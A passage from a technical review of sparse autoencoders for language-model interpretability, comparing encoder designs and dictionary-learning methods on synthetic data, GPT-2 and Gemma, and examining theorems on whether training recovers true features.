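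They compared four methods. The first was a standard SAE, and the second replaced its encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer. The third, sparse coding, optimised the codes directly while learning the dictionary. The fourth, inference-time optimisation, kept the dictionary of a trained SAE but solved for each code separately instead of using its encoder.

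| What the method was given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The true dictionary | The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimisation scored highest |
| Neither | On codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other three, which were close together. On the dictionary, sparse coding and the MLP both beat the SAE by about 10% |

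The first row isolates the encoder most cleanly because the SAE was trained directly on the right answers, so neither a wrong dictionary nor the sparsity penalty can explain its lower score. In the last row, each of the five runs had only 1,024 activations for training and another 1,024 for testing.

In this small, crowded setting, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.6 when coefficients have a typical size of 1, compared with 0.16 in the example with a million atoms, though only 13 inactive atoms can be mistaken for active ones. The paper describes the coefficients as standard normal, so about half are negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative values, which probably lowers the scores, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

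Two checks suggest that the result does not depend on these particular sizes. With 3 or 9 active atoms, sparse coding beat the SAE at almost every combination of m and d the researchers tried. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, as one would expect if the encoder limits the SAE. The MLP was only slightly better than the SAE across these settings. The researchers also repeated the known-codes experiment with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions, 20 active atoms and 500,000 activations, and the gap between the SAE and the MLPs grew slightly. Every MLP, whatever its width, overtook the SAE after about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations.

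When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, making some features much more common than others, as in language, lowered the scores from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still scored highest, but by a smaller margin.

### Interpretability on GPT-2

Nobody knows the true codes for a language model, so for GPT-2 Small the same study measured how well the learned atoms can be described in words. The researchers trained three methods on 406 million tokens of text, using 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 and a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. The methods were a ReLU SAE, a model with an MLP encoder of 8,448 hidden units, and a form of sparse coding that took 100 gradient steps per batch to find the codes.

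For 500 random atoms from each method, GPT-4o wrote a description based on the tokens that activated the atom most strongly. A second instance then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP.

The MLP encoder also had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active atoms (31 against 36). However, 22% of its atoms never activated, twice the SAE's share. O'Neill and colleagues think sparse coding scored low because they had not tuned it for this scale, but they do not explain the MLP's large lead.

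The best method here, an MLP encoder, still used amortised inference, computing each code in one pass. The rank argument does not apply to it, because a non-linear hidden layer with more than d units can give the final layer more than d independent inputs. It is therefore hard to attribute its higher score to a smaller amortisation gap, especially as the method that solved for each code separately did no better than the SAE.

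Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because they were concerned that a stronger one might find features that the network itself cannot access. The scores also don't settle this concern, because an atom can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, since a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and other computation. Vompa adds that transformers can in principle do iterative decoding themselves, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much language models do this.

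### How encoder errors change the dictionary

Errors in the codes carry over to the dictionary in an SAE, as they do in classical dictionary learning. The SAE's decoder takes the same kind of gradient step as in Olshausen and Field's method, but it uses the encoder's output ẑ instead of codes found by a separate search. For one activation x, each atom therefore moves along the residual x − Dẑ in proportion to its coefficient in ẑ.

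For example, suppose an SAE already has the dictionary a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), uses these atoms as encoder weights and adds a bias of −1.4 before the ReLU. The activation (1.2, 1.6) has the true code (0, 0, 2). Its dot products with the atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the encoder returns (0, 0.2, 0.6). The reconstruction is (0.36, 0.68), which leaves a residual of (0.84, 0.92).

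The atom a₂ should be inactive, but its coefficient is 0.2, so the step moves it in the direction 0.2 × (0.84, 0.92) = (0.168, 0.184). The sideways part, 0.168, turns a₂ towards a₃. Activations that really contain a₂ partly counteract this. For (0, 2), the encoder returns (0, 0.6, 0.2), and the sideways part of the step for a₂ is −0.072. If the two activations are equally common, a₂ still turns towards a₃. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the true dictionary, even though it started there and the data has no noise.

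FISTA, applied to the loss ℓ with λ = 0.2, gives the code (0, 0, 1.9) for the first activation. The residual is 0.1a₃, so the dictionary update can only lengthen a₃, and rescaling the atoms to length 1 undoes that. The ℓ1 penalty makes the coefficient too small here too, but it does not change any atom's direction.

The direction of the pull depends on the encoder. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1.5, the first activation turns a₃ away from a₂ and leaves the direction of a₂ unchanged. Training also adjusts W and the biases, which can remove the errors in an example this small. These adjustments cannot remove every error when many atoms are active together in an overcomplete dictionary, because of the rank argument.

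The synthetic experiment in which neither the codes nor the dictionary was known fits this account. The SAE and the MLP had the same kind of decoder, but the MLP learned a better dictionary. Inference-time optimisation scored highest when it had the true dictionary, but with the SAE's dictionary it predicted the codes no better than the SAE did. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found that running FISTA on a trained SAE's dictionary does not close the gap.

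### Encoders with more than one step

The oldest remedy is to give the encoder a few steps of an iterative algorithm. Each pass of ISTA has the form

z ← S(W₁x + W₂z), with W₁ = Dᵀ/L and W₂ = I − DᵀD/L

where S moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. The entry of W₂ for two different atoms is −(aᵢ · aⱼ)/L, so an active atom lowers the scores of atoms that overlap with it. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA) in 2010. It stacks a fixed number of these passes as the layers of a network and learns W₁, W₂ and the threshold from examples.

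LISTA needs far fewer passes than ISTA, but *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the speed-up holds for inputs that follow the training distribution. A network that works for every sparse code must satisfy extra conditions on its parameters. LISTA's matrix W₂ is also large. For the GPT-2 dictionary, it would have 285 million entries, compared with 13 million in D.

Vompa's encoder avoids storing W₂. It starts from an ordinary TopK code z, computes the residual r = x − Dz, adds Dᵀr times a learned step size to z, keeps the k largest entries and repeats. The step sizes are the only extra parameters, and each repetition takes about as much compute as a full pass through a TopK SAE.

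*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MP-SAE, an SAE that uses matching pursuit instead of an encoder matrix. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the coefficient and subtracts the atom's contribution. Unlike OMP, it does not refit earlier coefficients, so the residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest atom. The reconstruction error never rises from one step to the next, and users can change the number of steps after training. But the steps must run one after another, and each needs the inner products of all m atoms with a new residual.

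Vompa compared these encoders on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active atoms per code. The table gives the computation each encoder needs relative to one pass through a TopK SAE. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Encoder | Approximate cost | Variance explained, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
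|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| TopK with 4 refinement steps | 5 | 0.751 | 0.098 |
| TopK with 16 refinement steps | 17 | 0.758 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 17 | 0.762 | 0.041 |

For CLIP, most of the gain came from the first four refinement steps. For Qwen3-4B, more refinement made the loss worse, while matching pursuit cut the rise in loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large coefficients dominating the language model's activations, which suits matching pursuit because it removes the largest contribution first.

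However, better reconstruction does not imply better atoms. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso that uses synthetic data with known features, found that MP-SAEs reconstructed the data better than simpler SAEs but recovered the true features less well. The MP-SAEs used small overlaps between atoms to fit each activation more closely. MOD's failure with fully converged codes in Christie and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause.

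Inference-time optimisation needs no extra training, but O'Neill and colleagues count about as many operations in each iteration as in one full SAE pass. Running 100 iterations therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as the SAE, and the method still uses the SAE's dictionary. By the same counts, the MLP encoder for GPT-2 takes about six times as much computation as the SAE.

BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder. It gives each atom a probability of being active and updates these probabilities over about ten steps, with overlapping atoms suppressing one another. It also rescales the dictionary updates so that rare atoms can learn about as fast as common ones.

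The paper tested BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 524,000 atoms and 50 million training tokens. One test measured how accurately a single atom can predict a label, averaged over 113 classification tasks. BeFOND scored 0.789, and the best one-step SAE with the same training budget scored 0.774. Another test measured how well one attribute of an entity can be changed without disturbing the others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best one-step SAE scored 0.748. The paper lists BeFOND's extra computation as a limitation.

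Another iterative method in the same comparison also solved for each code separately but updated its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It scored 0.751 and 0.685 on the two tests, both lower than the one-step SAEs' scores.

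## Which fails first in a trained sparse autoencoder, the dictionary or the encoder?

A trained SAE can return a wrong code because its atoms point in the wrong directions or because its encoder makes errors even when the atoms are right. On synthetic data, an experimenter can separate the two faults by replacing one part at a time and measuring how much the codes improve. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this and concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Their results support this for large dictionaries trained on few activations. For small dictionaries, some of the results suggest that the encoder is the bottleneck, and encoder errors during training may also cause the dictionary's errors.

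### Data with withheld combinations

Each synthetic code has m features, and in most of the experiments k = 10 of them are active, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random Gaussian matrix turns the code into an activation. The number of dimensions follows the compressed sensing formula 2k ln(m/k), which gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and 139 for 10,000. The researchers trained on 5,000 activations except when they varied the amount of data.

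The task is to predict whether the coefficient of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. In the training data, whenever feature 1 is active, the other nine active features come from the first half of the list. Activations without feature 1 use features from the whole list. In the test data, feature 1 appears only with features from the second half, a combination that never occurs in training.

The study compared five approaches:

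- **Oracle:** FISTA with the true dictionary.
- **Dictionary learning (DL-FISTA):** the method of optimal directions with FISTA as its coding step.
- **SAEs:** ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit versions.
- **Frozen dictionary:** FISTA with the dictionary of a trained SAE, in place of the SAE's encoder.
- **Linear probe:** a linear model that learns from labelled examples to read features directly from the activation.

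The researchers scored codes by MCC. They also trained a logistic classifier on each method's codes and measured its accuracy on the withheld combinations.

### Why new combinations defeat a linear probe

Take three atoms in the plane at 120° to each other: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose that the training data pair a₁ with a₂ and a₂ with a₃, but never a₁ with a₃. A probe with weights w = (1, 0.577) ignores a₂ and computes

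w · x = z₁ − z₃

The rule "w · x is above 0.5" is always right on the training pairs, because the score is exactly z₁ with a₁ and a₂ and is never positive with a₂ and a₃. When a₁ and a₃ appear together, the score is too low by z₃. For z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, it is 0.3, and the probe misses the feature. With uniform coefficients, the probe is right on only 62.5% of the withheld pairs. It has only two weights, so it cannot measure z₁ correctly without being affected by the other two atoms.

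Barin-Pacela and colleagues derived the accuracy for general angles between the atoms and confirmed it by simulation. Per-input inference doesn't have this problem, because every non-negative code with at most two active atoms is unique in this dictionary.

A stronger SAE encoder can fail in the same way as the probe. In a similar problem with three features, adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made its codes for the training pairs nearly perfect, which almost closed the amortisation gap on those pairs. But the encoder assigned the activations of the withheld pair to pairs it had seen in training.

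### More features, more dimensions and more data

The oracle's MCC stayed at 0.95 or above from 50 to 10,000 features. On withheld combinations, its MCC was at least 0.83 and its accuracy about 0.97. This confirms that compressed sensing can recover the codes when D is known, but it doesn't show that 5,000 activations are enough to learn D.

Dictionary learning worked well up to about 500 features, with an accuracy of 0.92 on withheld combinations against 0.83 for the linear probe. With 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3 and its accuracy dropped below the probe's. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests the problem was a poor dictionary rather than a failure to generalise. The SAEs had an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over probing the raw activations.

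With 50 to 200 features, the oracle jumped to near-perfect recovery at roughly the number of dimensions the formula predicts, and dictionary learning did the same with somewhat more. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5.

With 100 features, the researchers also varied the training data from 100 to 100,000 activations. Dictionary learning's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 or more, its accuracy on withheld combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the probe. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the amount of data increased.

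### Replacing the encoder

In most cases, solving for new codes on a trained SAE's dictionary barely helped. The SAE's own codes and the codes from FISTA, whether started from zero or from the SAE's codes, all had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4. Dictionary learning on the same data reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes.

The learned atoms had about the right length but the wrong direction. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity with the true atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and dictionary learning. The formula gives 125 dimensions for this many features. In that space, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a given atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it, so these dictionaries were hardly better than random ones.

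The codes were also poor. When ten of 5,000 features were truly active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, and only about one of them was correct. Refitting the coefficients of the activated atoms by least squares made the codes worse.

TopK with 100 features was an exception, since its encoder was clearly weaker than its dictionary. Its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87. The encoder's codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiments that varied the data, and about half of the atoms it activated were wrong. The encoder did poorly because of interference, which has a standard deviation of about 0.27 with ten active features in 47 dimensions, while the average coefficient is only 0.5. This much noise causes errors in a one-step encoder even if its atoms are right.

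It is unclear whether TopK's advantage survives at larger sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that it vanishes, and report that with 5,000 features, 97% of the atoms TopK activated were wrong. But a figure caption in the same paper gives TopK cosines above 0.9 at every size.

The published versions also differ in their main conclusion. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the dictionary the limiting factor. In their abstract for the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they attribute the failures on new combinations to the encoder and report that per-input inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary.

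### Tests on language models

The study also compared the methods on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained a classifier to label texts from the codes and measured its accuracy on new texts. For Pythia they used 2,048 atoms, 50,000 training tokens and eight text classification datasets, and trained with three random seeds. For Gemma they used 16,384 atoms and activations from layer 12.

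These tests cannot measure recovery, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives this as a reason to judge SAEs by their performance on practical tasks instead. But an SAE can perform well without recovering the true features, because a classifier can combine several wrong atoms into the right answer.

In an extreme case from the synthetic data, with 10,000 features, the linear probe's MCC was 0.07, but its AUC for the label was about 0.93. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) The probe had learned to predict this label from examples, but its estimates of the other features were nearly useless.

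### How strong is the case against the dictionary?

The frozen-dictionary test shows that better inference cannot repair most of these SAE dictionaries, but not why the dictionaries were bad. The difficulty of dictionary learning is one possible explanation, and the study leaves at least two others open.

The SAEs may miss the true dictionary partly because their sparsity penalty is weak. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 for each input, although only ten were truly active. Their training penalty had a weight of 0.0001, against 0.1 for FISTA. Only sparsity distinguishes the true dictionary from its many alternatives, so training that leaves nearly all atoms active does little to favor it.

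The researchers noticed the mismatch and varied FISTA's penalty from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and a frozen dictionary, the best penalty gave an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder, but this was still far below the oracle. This rules out a poorly chosen inference penalty as the explanation for the remaining gap. But the dictionaries came from SAEs trained with the weak penalty, so the check does not show whether training with a stronger one would have produced better atoms.

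The other explanation is a shortage of data. The number of activations stayed at 5,000 while the number of features grew, so each feature appeared less often.

| Features | Activations | Average appearances of each feature | MCC of dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | about 0.3 |

With 10,000 features, about 70 would never appear. There are also twice as many atoms as activations, so a dictionary could use each activation, scaled to length 1, as its own atom. Every code would then have one active atom instead of ten. If the true atoms have length 1, the typical ℓ1 norm would also fall from about 5 to about 1.8. This useless dictionary therefore gives sparser codes than the true one by both measures, and no method that optimizes only for sparsity and low error could be expected to recover the true dictionary.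 The collapse at 10,000 features is weak evidence about what dictionary learning could do with more data.

### Studies in which the encoder was the limit

When O'Neill and colleagues trained on the true codes, the one-step encoder scored about 0.1 below a wider network, although no dictionary was involved. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the frozen-dictionary test at a larger scale, with a million 768-dimensional activations. The table shows some of its results for the case where all features were equally common.

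| SAE | Features | Cosine of learned and true atoms | MCC of the SAE's codes | MCC with FISTA on the same dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the dictionary was nearly right, most of the remaining error came from the encoder, and replacing the encoder with FISTA removed most of it. FISTA did not help when the dictionary was wrong. The two studies agree on both points, but they differ in how often their SAEs learned a good dictionary, and their settings may partly explain why.

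| | O'Neill and colleagues | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coefficients | normal, either sign | uniform between 0 and 1 | positive, close to 1 |
| Active features | 3 of 16 | mostly 10 of 50 to 10,000 | about 60 of 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Dimensions | 8 | 47 for 100 features | 768 |
| Training activations | 1,024 | mostly 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

O'Neill and colleagues' data included negative coefficients, which put a ReLU encoder at a disadvantage it did not have in the other two studies.

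The difficulty of one-step encoding depends on the size of the interference relative to the coefficients. This ratio is about 0.5 with 100 features and 0.3 with 10,000 in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data, and about 0.3 in Choi and colleagues' data. By this measure, encoding was no harder in the setting where recovery collapsed than in one where a ReLU SAE learned nearly perfect atoms. However, uniform coefficients include many small ones, which are harder to detect.

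With 12,288 features, each one appeared about 4,900 times in Choi and colleagues' data, roughly a thousand times as often as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' largest setting. Even with this much data, the SAEs' recovery fell sharply as the dictionary grew or as some features became much rarer than others.

DL-FISTA jumps to the least-squares dictionary after each coding step, while SAEs take small gradient steps. In Christie and colleagues' experiment, the method of optimal directions failed with fully converged codes, which suggests that such jumps can be fragile. Choi and colleagues tried to include DL-FISTA in their comparison but could not get stable results from it. So DL-FISTA's failure at 10,000 features may partly come from its optimiser rather than from dictionary learning in general.

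### Why the two faults are linked

The frozen-dictionary test treats the dictionary and the encoder as separate parts, but training shapes each one through the other. Write r = x − Dẑ for the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, a gradient step for a ReLU SAE changes atom i and row i of the encoder matrix W in proportion to

- ẑᵢ r for the atom,
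- (aᵢ · r) x for the row, if the atom is active.

The atom's update depends on the encoder's output ẑᵢ, and the encoder row's update depends on the current atom aᵢ. If the encoder activates an atom on the wrong inputs, the atom turns towards whatever those inputs contain. The encoder then learns to detect inputs that the altered atom helps to reconstruct, including the wrong ones.

Replacing the encoder with exact inference after training can therefore make the dictionary seem responsible for damage that the encoder caused. In the example with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), one-step codes turned a₂ towards a₃ even though training started from the true dictionary. Suppose a₂ ends up at (0.2, 0.98), and take the activation (0, 2), which is exactly two units of the original a₂. If negative coefficients are allowed, exact ℓ1 minimisation returns 2.04 units of the altered atom and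 −0.41 units of a₁. The code is wrong even with exact inference, so the error would be attributed to the dictionary.

Testing whether the encoder caused the damage requires changing how the codes are computed during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues came close to this by using SAE dictionaries as the starting point for DL-FISTA. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary improved from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, while a random start began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to get there. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds. The SAEs had stopped at dictionaries that the alternating method could still improve. With 5,000 features or more, the SAE dictionaries gave no head start.

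Choi and colleagues went further and removed the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, runs FISTA on every activation before each dictionary update. It then refits the active coefficients without the ℓ1 penalty, and penalises atoms that are active together and point in similar directions. It recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including 12,288 features with very unequal frequencies. Existing SAE designs generally did worse as the settings became harder. These included the design from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, which keeps a one-step encoder but pushes the dictionary towards the RIP.

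ConSDL's success is good evidence that dictionaries of this size can be learned from a million activations, and that one-step encoding is part of what stops SAEs from learning them. It doesn't show how much the encoder alone contributed, because refitting and the similarity penalty also changed the training. Choi and colleagues tested those additions separately only on activations from real models. On Pythia-160M, FISTA alone left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms unused and explained 69% of the variance. Adding the refit left no atoms unused and raised the variance explained to 92%, but about 3,200 atoms were still near-duplicates until the similarity penalty removed them.

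## What has been proved about sparse autoencoders that learn the dictionary themselves?

Choi and colleagues recovered large synthetic dictionaries, but only after removing the encoder. Several theorems address whether training an autoencoder can still find the dictionary when the encoder is kept. They all assume that the activations have the form x = Dz, sometimes with noise, where z is sparse and D is unknown. Most also assume that the encoder and decoder weights are tied, so the SAE has a single learned vector wᵢ for each true atom aᵢ.

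### Training that starts near the true dictionary

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied a tied ReLU autoencoder trained on squared reconstruction error alone. They assumed a dictionary with low mutual coherence μ and non-negative codes with at most k active atoms, whose coefficients lie in a fixed range.

Under these assumptions, the encoder finds the right support with high probability if every wᵢ is already close to aᵢ. The score of atom i is

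wᵢ · x = zᵢ(wᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(wᵢ · aⱼ)

If wᵢ lies within δ of aᵢ, then wᵢ · aᵢ is at least 1 − δ, and each wᵢ · aⱼ is at most δ + μ. On average, the interference is therefore at most k(δ + μ) times the mean coefficient. Setting the bias to minus twice that amount makes the output zero for nearly all inactive atoms, and the output for active atoms stays nonzero if their coefficients are large enough.

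Rangamani and colleagues also proved that the average gradient of the loss is nearly zero throughout a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. For atom i, the gradient is roughly α(wᵢ − aᵢ) plus error terms, where α is of order k/m because atom i appears in only that share of the activations. The first term moves wᵢ towards aᵢ during training, but the proof only bounds the error terms from above, and this bound can be larger than the first term. So the theorem does not establish that training moves closer to the true dictionary, even from a nearby start.

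The neighbourhood is also small, since its radius has to shrink faster than 1/k², which is about 0.02 for k = 7. The paper's simulations suggest that the true dictionary is near a local minimum, but they used codes with only one or two active atoms.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent does converge from a close start. They also tie the weights and rescale each wᵢ to length 1 after every step. The idea is easiest to see when each activation is a single atom with coefficient 1. If the encoder finds the right support, neuron i fires only on aᵢ, so its average gradient involves only aᵢ and wᵢ. With a hard threshold instead of a bias, a suitable step size and λ = wᵢ · aᵢ, one step replaces wᵢ by

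(1 − λ²)wᵢ + λaᵢ

and then rescales it. If wᵢ starts 0.12 away from aᵢ, λ is about 0.993, so the old vector gets a weight of only 0.014. After one step the distance is about 0.002.

When several atoms are active, the other atoms disturb the average, so the method converges only to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. For non-negative codes, the squared error summed over all atoms falls by a constant factor per step until it reaches order k³/m.

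As in the theorem of Arora and colleagues, the starting distance can be at most of order 1/log d per atom, and the number of atoms at most a constant times d. For non-negative codes, the coherence must be at most about 1/(k log d). With constants set to one, d = 4,096 and a coherence of 1/√d, this allows seven active atoms. The theorem also assumes infinitely many samples.

ReLU causes an extra difficulty because it needs a negative bias to silence inactive atoms while W is still inaccurate, and that bias also distorts the coefficients and hence the gradient. In their analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found no constant bias that silences the inactive atoms and keeps the distortion small enough, so their algorithm shrinks the bias as W improves. The theorem does not cover a bias learned by gradient descent, as in ordinary SAE training, or the sparsity penalty that such training usually includes.

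An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the starting point matters even when the problem is easy. The data had only ten atoms in 784 dimensions, with one active at a time and a little noise. They started a ReLU autoencoder from a perturbed copy of the true atoms, from the principal components of the data, or at random. When the noise was small, the reconstruction loss fell in all three cases, but neither the principal components nor the random start led to the true atoms.

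### How features shrink and vanish

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study what the best possible SAE would compute, whether or not training would find it. They assume that features are non-negative and independently active with the same probability p, and they leave out biases and sparsity penalties.

An example with two features in one dimension shows their main point. The atoms are 1 and −1, so x = z₁ − z₂. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement of opposite pairs in their toy network. A tied ReLU SAE with the true atoms activates the first feature with value x when x is positive, and the second with value −x when x is negative.

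| True code | Activation | Code from the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) |

In the third row, the first feature shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and the second vanishes. In the last row, both vanish. The reconstruction is exact in every row, so the loss is zero and training makes no correction.

A better encoder would not help here. Because the dictionary has a spark of 2, the codes (1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0) can produce the same activation x, so x does not determine which code produced it. Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation would also return (0.2, 0).

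In other cases, the encoder misses more features than it has to. Cui and colleagues give an example with three atoms at 120° to each other in the plane and the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation returns (0.4, 0.2, 0), the true code with 0.3 subtracted from every coefficient. No method can recover all three features from this activation, but the SAE also misses the second one, which ℓ1 minimisation detects.

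Cui and colleagues' general claim that SAEs fail rests on a theorem, not on these examples. According to the theorem, the true dictionary minimises the SAE's loss whenever the atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, even if several features are active together. This is true for opposite pairs, where the reconstruction is always exact, but false for the three atoms at 120°, where the SAE returns only half of x = a₁ + a₂. An SAE with the four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduces every vector in the plane exactly, so its loss is lower.

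The proof is wrong because it checks only that the reconstruction error averages to zero, which does not make the loss minimal. The examples still show that an SAE with exactly the right atoms can return wrong codes. But the four-atom SAE reveals a more basic problem, which is that without a sparsity penalty or a bias, a ReLU SAE with at least 2d atoms can reach zero loss on any data, whatever the true features are.

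### Recovery when features almost never overlap

Cui and colleagues' positive result concerns extreme sparsity. With m features, each active with probability p, the probability that exactly one is active is about mp when p is very small, and the probability that two or more are active is about (mp)²/2. The loss depends only on non-zero activations, and as p goes to zero, nearly all of these contain a single feature.

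Suppose also that no two atoms have a positive inner product. Then, as with the three atoms at 120°, a ReLU encoder that uses the true atoms returns the exact code whenever only one feature is active, so its loss is zero. This is consistent with the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues because that argument applies only when at least two atoms are active.

Both conditions are restrictive:

- The expected number of active features, mp, must be far below one. In a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active on average, mp is 40.
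- At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 8d atoms.

The condition on inner products matters less for other encoders. For example, TopK with k = 1 works even when atoms have positive inner products, because an atom that is active alone always has the highest score.

Cui and colleagues also claim that if the SAE has exactly m atoms, the true dictionary is the only minimum, up to the order of the atoms, but this is false in general. Let the true atoms be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and rotate all four by 45°. For the input (1, 0), two of the rotated atoms each get a score of 0.707, and their sum weighted by these scores is (1, 0). The same holds for every other input, so the rotated SAE has zero loss but no correct atoms. The published proof covers only the case where D is the identity matrix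 and then extends the conclusion to all dictionaries. An ℓ1 penalty would favour the true atoms in this example, because their code for (1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1, compared with 1.41 for the rotated atoms, but the theorem doesn't include the penalty.

The paper's synthetic experiment used 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each learned atom responded to fewer true features on average. This supports the trend but does not test the theorem, since at most 40 atoms in 20 dimensions can have no positive overlap with one another.

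### Reweighting the reconstruction error

When features do overlap, Cui and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the loss. Write e = z − ẑ for the error in the code. With the true dictionary as weights, the reconstruction error is De, so the SAE's loss is ‖De‖² when the quantity of interest is ‖e‖². They multiply each dimension of the reconstruction error by its own weight, which gives

‖ΓDe‖² = ‖e‖² + eᵀ(DᵀΓ²D − I)e

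where Γ is the diagonal matrix of weights. The aim is to choose Γ so that the last term is small. Cui and colleagues argue for larger weights on dimensions that carry few features. Since nobody can observe this directly, they use the variance of each dimension as a stand-in.

Reweighting the reconstruction error cannot fix the two-feature example. The code error for (1, 0.8) is (0.8, 0.8), which D maps to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the reconstruction error is zero under any weighting. The same is true of any code error that D maps to zero.

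It can still redirect training towards detectable errors. On the synthetic data, it brought the codes closer to the truth when features were not very sparse. On the small language model Pythia-160M, it made a language model's predictions of an atom's activity from a description more accurate by 3.8 percentage points, averaged over the 12 layers. This measures how easy the atoms are to describe, not recovery.

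### Controlling how often each neuron fires

The results described so far either assume that training starts close to the true dictionary or do not consider training. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a modified training algorithm recovers all the features when the data come from their model, in which the codes are sparse and non-negative and the number of features can exceed d by any polynomial factor. They also define when the data determine the features, in the spirit of the classical uniqueness theorems, because many dictionaries can fit the same activations.

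Their algorithm uses tied weights and no sparsity penalty. Instead, it adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron fires at a chosen rate:

1. Rescale each activation to length 1, and train all parameters except the biases on reconstruction error.
2. Every 50 steps or so, measure how often each neuron has fired.
3. If a neuron has fired more often than its target rate, lower its bias by a fraction of its highest recent score.
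4. If it has fired less than about once in a million activations, raise its bias, so that it does not stay dead.
5. Keep every bias between −1 and 0.

The version for language models, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the neurons into groups with different target activation rates, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%, because some features are much more common than others.

A low firing rate can turn a neuron's slight initial overlap with an atom into a strong one. Suppose 8 of 8,192 random atoms are active at a time, each with coefficient 1, in 4,096 dimensions, and the SAE has 65,536 neurons with random initial weights. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of 0.016 with a given atom, but the best of the 65,536 neurons reaches about 0.067. The interference in that neuron's score has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so activations that contain the atom score about 1.5 standard deviations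 higher on average.

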